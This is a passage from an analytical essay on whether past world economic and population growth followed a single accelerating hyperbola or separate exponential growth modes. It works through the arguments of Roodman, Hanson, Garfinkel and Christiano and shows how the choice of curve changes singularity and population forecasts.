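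Calculus represents innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly. This may be accurate enough when growth is 1% a year, but not when it is 1% an hour. Real inventions take time to adopt, and a simulation with delays would never reach infinity. It could still reach enormous numbers, so removing the infinity leaves most of the forecast intact. The line on Roodman's graph passes $500 trillion in 2037, about seven times the output of 2019.

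Natural resources are a more serious omission. The economy depends on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior, which sets a practical ceiling on output. Roodman added a stock of natural resources to his simulated economy with several inputs, which he had set up to explode around 1800. The stock renews itself by 0.1% a year, and production depletes it. At first the stock grows and helps production, so take-off comes about a thousand years sooner. Then the surge in output uses up the resources faster than they can recover, and output crashes to zero.

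Roodman hopes this is unrealistic. His model fixes the share of output that goes into each input and the damage that each unit of output does, whereas people faced with a shortage would change what they consume, invest in and invent. Still, the simulation shows that the same feedback can produce a long acceleration without any infinity. The simplest version's impossible prediction, which critics often cite against accelerating-growth models, is therefore not a good reason to reject them all.

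Roodman concludes that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly caused by AI. More generally, he takes the results to mean "that the human project is intrinsically unstable". Output might soar, collapse, or do one and then the other, and forecasters who expect growth to settle at 2.5% or less are underestimating all three possibilities.

This reading is easier to defend than a date because it doesn't require B to be exactly 0.55 or today's growth to be on the curve. It does require growth to keep responding to the size of the economy, and the figures since 1960 count against that. The reading is also much harder to test than a date. Steady growth until the 2060s would discredit the 2047 estimate, but someone who expects instability could still say the break had yet to come. Roodman leaves open whether the recent slowdown is permanent or a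 pause that could last a century.

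## Was past growth one accelerating curve or a few separate jumps?

Roodman suspected that his model handled the nineteenth-century surge and the steadiness of recent growth badly because it had only one variable. Another explanation is that growth accelerates only occasionally and is roughly steady in between. Robin Hanson had already modelled history this way in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times up to 2000), which divides the past two million years into a few long periods of roughly exponential growth, called growth modes.

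### Hanson's equation

Hanson started from De Long's preferred output series and replaced Deevey's population figures for the period before 10,000 BCE. He used 10,000 people for 2 million BCE, from genetic evidence, and half a million for 750,000 BCE. This gave him 54 estimates of world output. His simplest model adds up several exponentials:

W = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

W is world output, t is time, each D is the doubling time of one mode, and each c sets that mode's starting size. A new mode begins as a sector too small to affect the total. If the sector makes up 1% of an otherwise almost static economy and doubles every 15 years, it takes about a century to match the rest. After that, the whole economy grows at close to the new sector's rate.

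Hanson needed a sum of four exponential terms to fit the data well: hunting (doubling every 230,000 years), farming (every 860 years), an unnamed mode (every 58 years) that takes over in 1730, and industry (every 15 years), which takes over in 1903. He found the 58-year mode hard to interpret, and it seemed to be there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

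The version he preferred combines the old sector, x, and the new one, y, with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

W = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

At a = 1 this is the plain sum. A higher a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it more gradual. Three modes are then enough.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth in output during the mode |
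|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150-fold | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250-fold | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145-fold | over 580-fold so far |

Hanson's first speed-up is from the evolution of animal brains to hunting. Maximum brain size doubled about every 34 million years over the last 550 million years, though Hanson concedes that brain size isn't directly comparable with output.

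He estimated a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. He interprets this to mean that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology improved farms.

These values of a imply a much more abrupt transition to farming than to industry, relative to the old sector's doubling time. In the formula, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two sectors' growth rates. Farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, roughly 1% of hunting's doubling time. Industry's weight makes the same rise in about 430 years, from about 1806 to 2234, which is nearly half of farming's doubling time. The "jump" to industry is therefore a smooth acceleration that covers the whole period with good data and is only half complete.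 Rising growth since 1800 is not enough evidence to distinguish this model from a hyperbola.

Hanson's two models miss the data by 1.8% and 1.7% on average, while the best hyperbola misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. This is weaker evidence for his models than it appears, because each has eight adjustable parameters, compared with three for the hyperbolic solution given earlier. He notes that the main errors come from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so successive errors are related, as they are in Roodman's model.

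The hunting mode depends on even fewer data. Growing from 10,000 people to half a million in 1.25 million years means doubling about every 220,000 years, which is almost exactly Hanson's fitted figure. But Roodman recalculated the half-million estimate as 9.65 million. If his figure were right, population would have fallen by more than half before farming began, and there would be no steady hunting mode to extrapolate from.

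### The next mode

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that each speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

Even if Hanson's assumption is right, the estimate is not very precise. When four numbers come independently from the same distribution, the fourth falls between the lowest and highest of the first three only half the time. Without the brain-size comparison there are only two past speed-ups, and the chance that the next one falls between them is a third. The estimate also depends on how one counts modes. In the four-term sum, the extra mode splits the industrial revolution into two smaller speed-ups, and the next doubling time could be anything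 from about two and a half weeks to four years.

To estimate when the current growth mode will end, Hanson assumed that it will last about as long as an earlier one, measured by total growth rather than years. Each past mode then gives one estimate of that date.

| Model and measure | Dates from economic modes | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Four-term sum, total growth in output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
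| Preferred model, total growth in output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Preferred model, doublings of the new sector after it becomes dominant | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these dates had passed without a new mode when Hanson wrote the paper. The others range from 2032 to 2162, so they have not yet been tested.

Hanson ran one out-of-sample test, refitting both models to data up to 1900 and using them to predict growth over the next century. The four-term sum predicted a 35-fold increase in output, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only a 22-fold increase. It got industry's doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but predicted that industry would become dominant in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that his models estimate speeds better than dates. The four-term sum's success is impressive, though he had chosen the number of terms after seeing the twentieth-century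 data.

Hanson's preferred model predicts growth since 2000 poorly. Its equation implies growth of about 5.5% in 2020, rising towards 11% over the following centuries, but actual growth averaged 3.6% a year in the 2010s. De Long's adjustment for new kinds of goods would raise that figure by only about 0.7 percentage points. The four-term sum implies steady growth of about 4.6%, which is much closer. A slowdown therefore counts against Hanson's preferred model too, though less than it does against the hyperbola.

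Hanson's forecasts have also varied with his method and between versions of his work. In a mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) suggested a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The same month, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued instead from the supply of investment capital and put the fast mode roughly a century and a half away. In the May 2000 version of his growth-modes paper, he wrote that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In a later abstract, he wrote only that the history "weakly suggests" such a change, with a doubling time measured in days.

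Hanson made a bolder forecast in the most widely read version, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he wrote that he expected a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. According to figures quoted in Econlib (2008), growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, and an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The printed range is closer to the result of using the 6.3-year doubling time, which the world economy has never reached. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the article's opening a bit too bold and said his last draft had used "may" where the magazine printed "I expect".

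In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicted that within about a century the economy would change, over no more than five years, to doubling every month or faster. One reader objected that if this happened in 2130, Hanson would be right but most people who had read the prediction would be dead.

Hanson also proposed testing the model against prehistory. He reasoned that if farming arrived as smoothly as industry did, growth should have accelerated gradually from about 100,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cited evidence that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already had artefacts typical of much later villages. But a continuously accelerating curve predicts gradual change just as well. Gradual change is also hard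 to reconcile with his fitted model, in which farming takes over far more abruptly than industry. A radiocarbon study described in TerraDaily's *New research shows same growth rate for farming, non-farming prehistoric people* gives further reason to doubt that farming was a jump.

Hanson has since changed his default forecast for the coming centuries in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias. *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* predicts an economic decline and a pause in innovation as population falls, starting in about 40 years and lasting several centuries. *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* gives his reasoning, which is that a smaller economy in the same growth mode finds proportionately fewer improvements. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* makes an exception if cheap human-level AI arrives before the decline has gone too far. His sequence of growth modes never required the next mode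 to arrive before something else interrupted growth.

### Garfinkel's test before 1700

Hanson showed that a few exponentials can describe the record. Ben Garfinkel asked whether the record before the Industrial Revolution shows any sign of hyperbolic growth. The two accounts differ most clearly in this period. Kremer's theory implies that growth rates rose with population for thousands of years, so the trend should be visible before 1700. It need not be visible if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition.

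In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and the discussion below it, Garfinkel describes fitting the equation

growth rate of population = s·P^B

to the standard population estimates from 10,000 BCE onward. Using data up to 1700, he found an interval for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. He then added later figures one at a time. B did not become clearly greater than zero until about 1750, and before then it was clearly below 1.

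If longer intervals get more weight, which is reasonable because the estimates are unevenly spaced, B is clearly above zero for most of the period, though still below 1. But Garfinkel traced this mostly to a single observation, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without it, B is again indistinguishable from zero until around the Industrial Revolution. He also compared an exponential curve with a hyperbola at B = 1. The exponential fitted better from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution. When he included the figure for 10,000 BCE, both fitted about equally badly.

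That first observation covers the initial spread of farming, so a person who believes in separate growth modes can accept it as evidence of acceleration and say the acceleration was the jump from foraging to farming. On this view, growth sped up twice in 12,000 years and showed no clear upward trend in between.

If the data are sound, an interval from −0.2 to 0.5 is strong evidence against B = 1. It doesn't show that B was zero, though, because it includes values such as 0.3, at which growth would still be hyperbolic. Garfinkel puts little weight on the regression because the population figures are so unreliable.

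His sympathy for a one-off transition comes more from history. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital, and changes in human biology may have driven much of their growth. Farmers could clear land, breed better crops and keep draught animals. Industrial societies added organised research and fossil fuels, so they no longer relied on plants and animals for nearly all their energy. He would be surprised if one equation with fixed parameters described all three.

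The historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, as Garfinkel summarises it, shows how such a transition might work. Expanding trade raised wages in England, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and coal was cheap enough to justify running them. Growth based on trade would normally have faded, but it lasted long enough to start a cycle of invention that spread to other countries.

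Garfinkel also points to China, which in the eighteenth century had something like 30 times Britain's population and was about as advanced as Britain. Historians typically find negligible technological progress there in that period, which would be hard to explain if more people reliably produced more ideas. China's population did surge in that century, but Garfinkel attributes the surge largely to crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, which grew on land unsuited to rice or wheat. In one set of estimates he cites, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter. Population growth can therefore accelerate for reasons that have little to do with people inventing more.

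### What the defenders of a smooth curve reply

Roodman's first objection was that most of Garfinkel's write-up tests whether B = 1 rather than whether B is above zero. He suggested "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?" as a better title. Garfinkel agreed that the broader question mattered more and said he had not fully revised the document to address it.

Roodman's second objection, that researchers need to specify what errors their models allow, applies to nearly everyone in the debate. Without specified errors, no data could refute Garfinkel's hypothesis that growth "tended to be roughly proportional" to output. Hanson's average errors of 1.7% and 10% don't show how probable errors that large would be if the curve were right.

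Garfinkel accepted this criticism too. He proposed that for the hyperbola to hold, B should not be significantly below 0.5 between 5000 BCE and 1700, given accurate data and a plausible error term. His own interval for B ends at about 0.5, so the hyperbola is a borderline case by this standard. But he had assumed normally distributed errors, and he acknowledged that Roodman's method might give a different answer.

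Because his own model had underpredicted output in 1820, Roodman conceded that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". He still objected that the episodic view lacks a theory. If output is a sum of exponentials, the sector behind each later revolution already existed two million years ago but was too small to measure. Growth in such a model also depends on the date, whereas a theory should explain how the economy's present state leads to its next one.

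Hanson's paper suggests, as a partial answer, that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that each increase in size may bring more chances of discovering one. Economists have built similar formal models. Garfinkel mentions some in which industry overtakes farming once technology is advanced enough. In *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Day and Walter describe a model in which population, technology and social organisation interact, and societies can switch between phases or collapse, and they derive probabilities for the various sequences of phases. But nobody in this debate has fitted a theory of jumps to world output with a proper error term.

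Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who wrote the reply about radiocarbon dates, also made a more general argument against separate exponentials. Anyone who proposes them must specify when each one takes over and how fast it grows. Many combinations are possible, so we should give each a low probability before seeing the data. A model with fewer parameters allows fewer combinations, so each can start with a higher probability. If the two models fit the data equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be right.

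Christiano also thinks the only reason to consider three exponentials is the popular belief in an agricultural and an industrial revolution. He argues that if Garfinkel distrusts old population guesses, he should distrust that belief too. Garfinkel replied that historians have evidence beyond world totals, though he admitted that they disagree on many points. He added that when a quantity's growth has recently risen, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits acceptably. He suspects that extending the curve usually predicts badly because the rise was a one-off change.

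Christiano's best numerical argument is that a single exponential does not fit the farming era. Suppose population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE. If it had grown at the same rate over the previous 10,000 years, it would have multiplied by 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000. Kremer's figures give only a 42-fold increase, so growth must have been much faster after 1 CE than before.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed fivefold growth, because the calculation raises it to nearly the sixth power.

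| Growth after 1 CE | Implied growth over the previous 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Fivefold by 1700 (Christiano's example) | 13,000-fold |
| 2.6-fold by 1700 (HYDE's central estimates) | about 250-fold |
| Twofold by 1500 (Christiano's alternative) | about 100-fold |

HYDE's own central estimates imply 53-fold growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which reduces the discrepancy from a factor of hundreds to about five. Christiano himself included the last row to show how an error in the 1 CE figure could make constant growth far more plausible.

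The argument is also weaker against Hanson's model than against a single exponential starting in 10,000 BCE. In Hanson's model, farming doesn't become dominant until 4856 BCE. Doubling every 909 years from then on gives roughly 40-fold growth by 1 CE and another 3.7-fold by 1700, close to the historical estimates. Christiano's calculation shows that growth accelerated between 10,000 BCE and 1700, but the acceleration could have come early, as farming spread. The result of Garfinkel's weighted regression depends on the same slow early growth.

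Christiano accepts that the move from finding food to producing it could have caused a sudden change, but he is less convinced about the move to industry. Garfinkel lists seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, transport, education and attitudes to commerce. Christiano argues that if each matters and they changed at different times, total growth should have risen smoothly. Garfinkel responds that they did change within the same few centuries, and that historians often describe them as a chain reaction, though he finds those accounts incomplete. Anton Howes, an economic historian in the same discussion, adds that any single improvement eventually stops raising output, as tractors do once every farm has one. Growth speeds up when improvements arrive closer together. An invention's effect on total growth also depends on its industry's share of the economy,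 so a great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown up in an economy that was mostly farming.

Christiano treats the gap between China and Europe as noise. In models like Roodman's, chance can shift an industrial revolution by about 500 years, so a lag of a few centuries is unsurprising. He would have bet on China growing and innovating quickly again within 500 or 1,000 years. This defence of the smooth curve is consistent, but it makes the curve hard to refute and of little use for predicting dates.

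### Why jumps can still lead to a singularity

The two sides disagree more about the past than about the future. In Hanson's preferred model, the growth rate doubled 7.9 times between hunting and farming, after output had doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode. Between farming and industry, the growth rate doubled 7.2 times, after output had doubled 7.6 times. In both cases the growth rate rose almost in proportion to output, as on a hyperbola with B at about 0.9. Although Hanson's model has separate jumps, this relationship between growth and output is roughly the one Kremer estimated.

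If the jumps continued, each mode would also be far shorter than the one before. A mode that doubled every two weeks would finish eight doublings in 16 weeks. With another 150-fold speed-up, the next would double about every two hours and end within a day. Any number of further modes would fit into the following hours, so output would again become infinite by a finite date. Roodman uses this point to argue that rejecting a smooth curve does not remove the singularity. Hanson considers an infinite series of modes unreasonable and expects growth to reach physical limits, probably within a few decades of the next jump.

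Cold Takes concludes that explosive growth this century would still have a good chance of happening even if past growth came in separate modes rather than through continuous acceleration. It considers the extrapolation from modes weaker, however, because there is no strong reason to expect modes to follow a regular pattern. Garfinkel similarly thinks that, given two jumps in the growth rate so far, a simple outside view should put the chance of at least one more above 50%. His estimate has no deadline, so it allows for centuries of ordinary growth before the next jump. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more jumps.

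The choice between the two accounts matters much more for predicting the date. On a hyperbola, the current growth rate and B determine the time left, and slow growth now is evidence that the explosion is far away or not coming. If growth comes in jumps, it should be steady between them, so the current rate is almost no help in predicting when the next jump will happen. Hanson illustrated how little warning a forecaster watching total output would have, using a new growth mode that first becomes noticeable in 2041. The new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% of that value in 2041, for example from 4% to 4.24%. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

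Among the alternatives to a hyperbola, Garfinkel favours a less tidy one than Hanson's. He suspects that growth in each era followed no neat curve and only stayed below a rough ceiling, which rose when people took up farming and again with industry. Christiano objected that an account like this makes no predictions. He argued that the more unexplained revolutions one adds, the closer one gets to saying that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so again soon. Garfinkel agreed, and replied that "we may in fact just be very ignorant." Christiano summed up his own forecast from the historical record as "maybe, maybe not", but still considered this an important change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

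## How far does the forecast depend on the curve that is chosen?

Much of the disagreement over whether growth is smooth or comes in separate jumps is about which equation to fit, and that choice changes estimates of the future far more than estimates of the past. Suppose an analyst knows only that world population was 2.07 billion in 1930 and 3.02 billion in 1960. A straight line through those points adds 0.95 billion people every 30 years. An exponential multiplies the population by 1.46 every 30 years. On a hyperbola with B = 1, 1 divided by population falls by the same amount every 30 years. The table extends these three curves and a hyperbola with B = 0.5 forward and backward in time.

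| Curve through 1930 and 1960 (billions of people) | 1700 | 1900 | 2020 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | below zero | 1.12 | 4.9 | never |
| Exponential | 0.11 | 1.42 | 6.4 | never |
| Hyperbola, B = 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.51 | 8.8 | 2104 |
| Hyperbola, B = 1 | 0.61 | 1.57 | 37 | 2025 |
| Estimated population | 0.59 | 1.64 | 7.9 | |

In 1945, halfway between the known points, all four curves lie between 2.46 and 2.55 billion. That difference is smaller than the error in most historical estimates. But by 2020 the highest curve is more than seven times the lowest.

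An analyst who chose the curve that best matched older figures would have made the worst forecast. Fitted to two twentieth-century figures, the hyperbola with B = 1 comes within 3% of HYDE's estimate for 1700, while the exponential is too low by a factor of five. But for 2020, the exponential is about a fifth too low, while the hyperbola is too high by nearly a factor of five.

The hyperbola's figure for 2020 is also very sensitive to the starting data, because the curve reaches infinity only five years later. Johansen and Sornette list slightly different milestones, 2 billion people in 1927 and 3 billion in 1960. These give 33 billion in 2020 and a singularity in 2026, the year von Foerster and colleagues predicted. Fitting the curve to 1950 and 1960 instead puts the singularity before 2010.

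### Choices made before fitting

An analyst has to decide which variable to study, when the series starts and ends, how far apart the observations are, what to do with outliers, and which functional form to use.

The choice of curve can depend on the variable being fitted. Korotayev and Malkov use B = 1 for population but find that B = 0.5 fits output better. Johansen and Sornette fitted their power law to the logarithm of world output, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. If the logarithm goes to infinity, output rises much faster than on an ordinary hyperbola. A fit to the logarithm also depends on the unit of measurement. An output of $41 trillion has a natural logarithm of 10.6 in billions of dollars and 31.3 in dollars, and a power law that fits one series won't fit the other unless the analyst adds a constant.

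The choice of period can matter more than the choice of curve. Bradshaw (2026) fitted a Ricker model, a standard equation in population ecology, to two phases of population history. The fit to the recent phase, in which growth slows as population rises, predicts a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people between 2067 and 2076. The fit to the earlier phase, in which growth sped up as population rose, gives a maximum of 2.5 billion, which the world passed around 1950.

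The spacing of the data and any outliers affect how much weight each period gets. Roodman's explosion date moved by 26 years when he used yearly instead of ten-yearly data for the period after 1950. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, pooled estimates from many sources, discarded those they judged to be gross errors, and smoothed the rest into a series of 206 values.

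*Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* (Golosovsky, 2010) lists several curves that other researchers have proposed to match both the hyperbolic growth before 1960 and the slowdown afterwards. They include sums of exponentials or S-shaped curves, "hyperexponential" curves, and S-shaped curves with a delay. All describe roughly the same record, but they give different forecasts.

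### What a close fit can show

Authors often support their choice of curve with R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025) reports an R² of 0.996 for a slightly simplified version of the 1960 population curve over the years 1000 to 1970. But a straight line through the six United Nations figures for 1960 to 2020 given earlier has an R² of 0.999. As with world output, the total variation in a series with a strong trend is so large that almost any curve that rises at about the right times will have a high R².

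Two series that both rise over time usually appear closely related, whether or not one affects the other. Yakovenko plots carbon dioxide in the atmosphere against world population and finds a nearly straight line from 1700 to 2000, with carbon dioxide rising 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. Burning fossil fuels does connect the two, but plotting carbon dioxide against the number of books in the world would probably have given a good line as well. After 2000 the line bends, because population growth slowed while carbon dioxide kept accumulating. Comparing growth rates instead of totals is a stricter test because it removes most of the shared trend.

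The order of the errors is often more informative than their size. Long runs of misses in the same direction, called serial correlation, are a sign that the curve has the wrong shape. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) fitted one hyperbola to world population since 500 CE. The fit looked good, but from about 1400 many of the points fell on the same side of the line. Nielsen took this as evidence of a break and fitted two curves instead.

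A curve with more parameters will nearly always fit better, so analysts use criteria that charge for each one. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). If n is the number of observations, k the number of parameters and E the average squared error, then for independent, normally distributed errors

AIC = n·ln(E) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(E) + k·ln(n)

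The model with the lower score is preferred. With 206 observations, an extra parameter lowers the AIC if it reduces E by more than about 1%, and the BIC if it reduces E by more than about 2.6%.

These thresholds are far too lenient if the observations depend on one another. Smoothing correlates the errors of neighbouring values. If that correlation were 0.8, the average of 206 values would be about as precise as the average of 23 independent ones. With 23 observations, the extra parameter would have to reduce E by 8% under AIC or 13% under BIC. The criteria also don't account for curves that the analyst tried and dropped, and they only rank the models being compared.

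Johansen and Sornette's population fits show that AIC and BIC give little protection against overfitting. Their basic curve has four parameters and reaches infinity in 2078. They then added three parameters for a wave that gets faster as the singularity approaches. This cut the typical error by a factor of about four and moved the date to 2056. With 20 independent observations, the version with the wave would score far better on both AIC and BIC.

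Adding the wave made the curve fit past data more closely but predict less accurately. Both fits used data up to 1998. Johansen and Sornette's published parameters imply that population would grow by about 84% between 1998 and 2020 on the basic curve and by about 120% with the wave. It actually grew by about a third. They expected growth to fall away from the curve near the singularity, so they would not necessarily have defended either number as a forecast.

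Testing the curve on held-out data is a better check, but the analyst has to choose which data to remove. Removing every other observation is too easy a test, because the neighbouring values nearly determine the missing one. Removing the oldest observations would have favoured the hyperbola in the opening example. The most relevant test removes the latest observations. When Johansen and Sornette did this, ending the data in 1990 or 1980 made little difference, but ending them in 1970 gave a significantly different fit. Their range of 2052 ± 10 years comes from the seven versions of the data that agreed and excludes the version ending in 1970.

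### Plotting against the time left

Johansen and Sornette could not determine the singularity date with ordinary least squares because many different solutions had almost the same error. They then made logarithmic plots of population against the time left until the singularity, using three possible dates. The plots didn't identify the date either, because the later dates fitted recent data better and early data worse.

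The plot can also make exponential or linear growth look hyperbolic, though neither reaches infinity at a finite date. If a population grows by exactly 1% a year for a century and the analyst chooses a singularity date 100 years after the data end, a straight line fits the plotted points with an R² of 0.992, and its slope implies a B of about 0.7. With the same date, a population that doubles over the century by adding the same number of people each year gives an R² of 0.97 and a B of about 1.

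When growth is plotted on a logarithmic vertical axis against the logarithm of the time left before a chosen date, an analyst can straighten many different histories by moving the date, at least over a limited range. If the date is far away, the logarithm of the time left changes almost evenly, so the horizontal axis is close to ordinary time and exponential growth looks straight. Bringing the date closer stretches out the most recent years, which straightens a steeper curve.

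Korotayev's best fits, with R² values of 0.999, come from a related plot of major events in the history of the universe, life and humanity. One list, by the forecaster Theodore Modis, has 27 events from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used it in *The Singularity Is Near*. The other list, by the physicist Alexander Panov, begins with the origin of life. Korotayev divided 1 by the number of years until the next event to get a rate of change, then compared that rate with the time left until a singularity. For Modis's list the result was roughly

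rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

and for Panov's it was almost the same, with 1.886 in place of 2.054 and a singularity in 2027.

An invented list of events can give a curve of the same shape. Suppose the events happened 1 billion, 100 million, 10 million and 1 million years ago, and so on. The gap after each event is nine-tenths of the time from that event to the present, so the rate, which is one divided by the gap, is 1.11 divided by that time. Anyone who chooses events in roughly equal numbers for each tenfold step back in time will get a similar curve. People tend to do this anyway, because they know more about recent history and divide it more finely.

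The R² is very high because the dates span a huge range. Modis puts 71 million years between the first mammals and the first flowering plants, which makes the rate about 50% higher than the fitted curve, but a difference that size is barely visible on a scale that runs from billions of years to decades.

Korotayev had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events. He began to take the pattern seriously because they had worked separately, from entirely different sources, and still produced nearly the same equation. Their agreement is evidence that the pattern isn't one author's invention, but both could still have divided recent history more finely for the same reason.

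The agreement among the singularity dates is less impressive than it seems, because only the latest events can determine them. Moving the singularity by 30 years makes no visible difference to how well the curve fits an event 4 billion years ago. Panov's last interval runs from the information revolution in 1950 to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Multiplying those 41 years by 1.886 and adding them to 1950 gives 2027, the fitted date. If Panov had ended the interval with an event in 2007, the same calculation would have given 2058.

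### Three histories from one record

Nielsen and Yakovenko each plot 1 divided by population against time, and Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues plot growth rates, so none of them chooses a singularity date in advance. They still disagree about when growth was hyperbolic.

| Period | Nielsen | Yakovenko | Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5500 BCE | hyperbolic | exponential | hyperbolic |
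| 5500–3000 BCE | hyperbolic | exponential | exponential |
| 1100–1680 CE | hyperbolic, with a delay from 1200 to 1400 | slowly accelerating | exponential |
| 1700 to the mid-twentieth century | hyperbola that began in 1400, infinite in 2037 | new hyperbola, infinite in 2030 | new hyperbola, infinite in 2026 |

Even one team can get different answers from the same data. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues see steady exponential growth between 10,000 and 5500 BCE when they plot population on a logarithmic scale, but the same period looks hyperbolic when they plot growth rates.

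The most important disagreement is over whether the population trend changed around 1700. Nielsen finds no change and concludes that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on population growth. Yakovenko dates a change to 1693, when the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled on his curves, and attributes the change to industry and fossil fuels.

Most of this difference comes from the figures for the late Middle Ages. Nielsen's curve nearly doubles between 1400 and 1700, from about 350 million people to 660 million, so fast growth afterwards looks like a continuation. Yakovenko's earlier curve rises by only 28% over the same period, from about 460 million to 590 million, and on that curve growth clearly speeds up around 1700. Nielsen and Yakovenko used different compilations of historical estimates, and the fits can't show which compilation is right.

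Nielsen's parameters also imply several singularity dates. The hyperbola fitted to 10,000–500 BCE reaches infinity in about 103 BCE, the one for 500–1200 CE in 2013, and the one for 1400–1950 in 2037. A single hyperbola fitted to the whole period since 500 CE gives 2078, later than the fit to either part. The delay between 1200 and 1400 shifted the later points, so a straight line through the reciprocals of all the data has a gentler slope and reaches zero later.

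Nielsen describes this record as remarkably stable, with hyperbolic growth for 89% of the past 12,000 years. Describing the record this way takes six fitted numbers and several chosen break dates, and the curves leave out the transitions. The three hyperbolas ended about 400, 800 and 87 years before their singularities. Nielsen's later paper, *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), also gives 87 years for the last one. A forecaster who trusts this account should expect the next hyperbola to end long before its singularity too.

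### What comes after the hyperbola

Since growth has slowed, recent authors have had to choose a second curve to continue the first. Yakovenko borrowed a method from quantum physics that turns the singularity into a peak. In place of the time left, T − t, his formula uses

√((T − t)² + τ²)

where τ sets the width of the peak. The expression never reaches zero, so population stays finite. Far from T it behaves almost exactly like the original hyperbola.

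*The Mathematics of Population Growth* (Yakovenko, 2024), an abstract for a talk, used data up to 2022 and put the population peak in 2026, at slightly more than 8 billion people. The paper published in 2025 used data up to 2023 and put the peak in 2030, at 8.23 billion, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

The forecast date depends on the shape chosen for the peak. Yakovenko reports that singularity dates of 2040 and 2050 fit the data up to 2000 reasonably well, but that with those dates his formula cannot match the years since. A different formula could match them. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had applied a similar correction to the number of people added each year instead of to the total, which makes population level off without falling. He expected the yearly increase to peak in 2007, then changed the year to 2000 after the peak had passed.

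World population has already diverged from Yakovenko's forecast. In autumn 2026 it was about 8.3 billion, above his predicted maximum, and was growing by about 0.9% a year, when his curve implied less than 0.4%. He fitted the curve to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations, but that difference can't explain the gap in growth rates.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues start from nearly the same hyperbola as Yakovenko but continue it quite differently. In the period since 1966, which they call "reversed criticality", population is proportional to the number of years since 1919 raised to the power 1.1, so it has grown in nearly a straight line. Both curves describe the last three centuries well, but extending theirs from today's population gives about 15 billion people in 2100, while Yakovenko's gives about 3.5 billion.

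Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *2064 global population crisis scenario predicted by the most general dynamic model*, try to cover every period with a single equation from the physics of glass:

dy/dt = (y/τ)·e^(Ky)

Here y is population and τ sets the time scale. As population grows, the growth rate rises if K is positive and falls if K is negative. K is set to about 0.046 for the industrial era and −0.032 since 1970. An equation whose main parameter can change whenever growth changes will fit almost any history, and it can't be used to forecast until someone specifies the next value of K.

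The date of 2078 for runaway growth assumes that K becomes positive again. In their abstract, Zaccone and Trachenko give this date for a future that continues "along a similar pattern as the past decades", but K has been negative in their fit since 1970. With that negative K, there is no runaway growth, but the equation still gives about 74 billion people in 2260. They also report that runaway growth starts only when K exceeds about 0.0467. The equation has no such threshold, because the population reaches infinity in finite time for every positive K. The threshold probably comes from how they solved the equation numerically.

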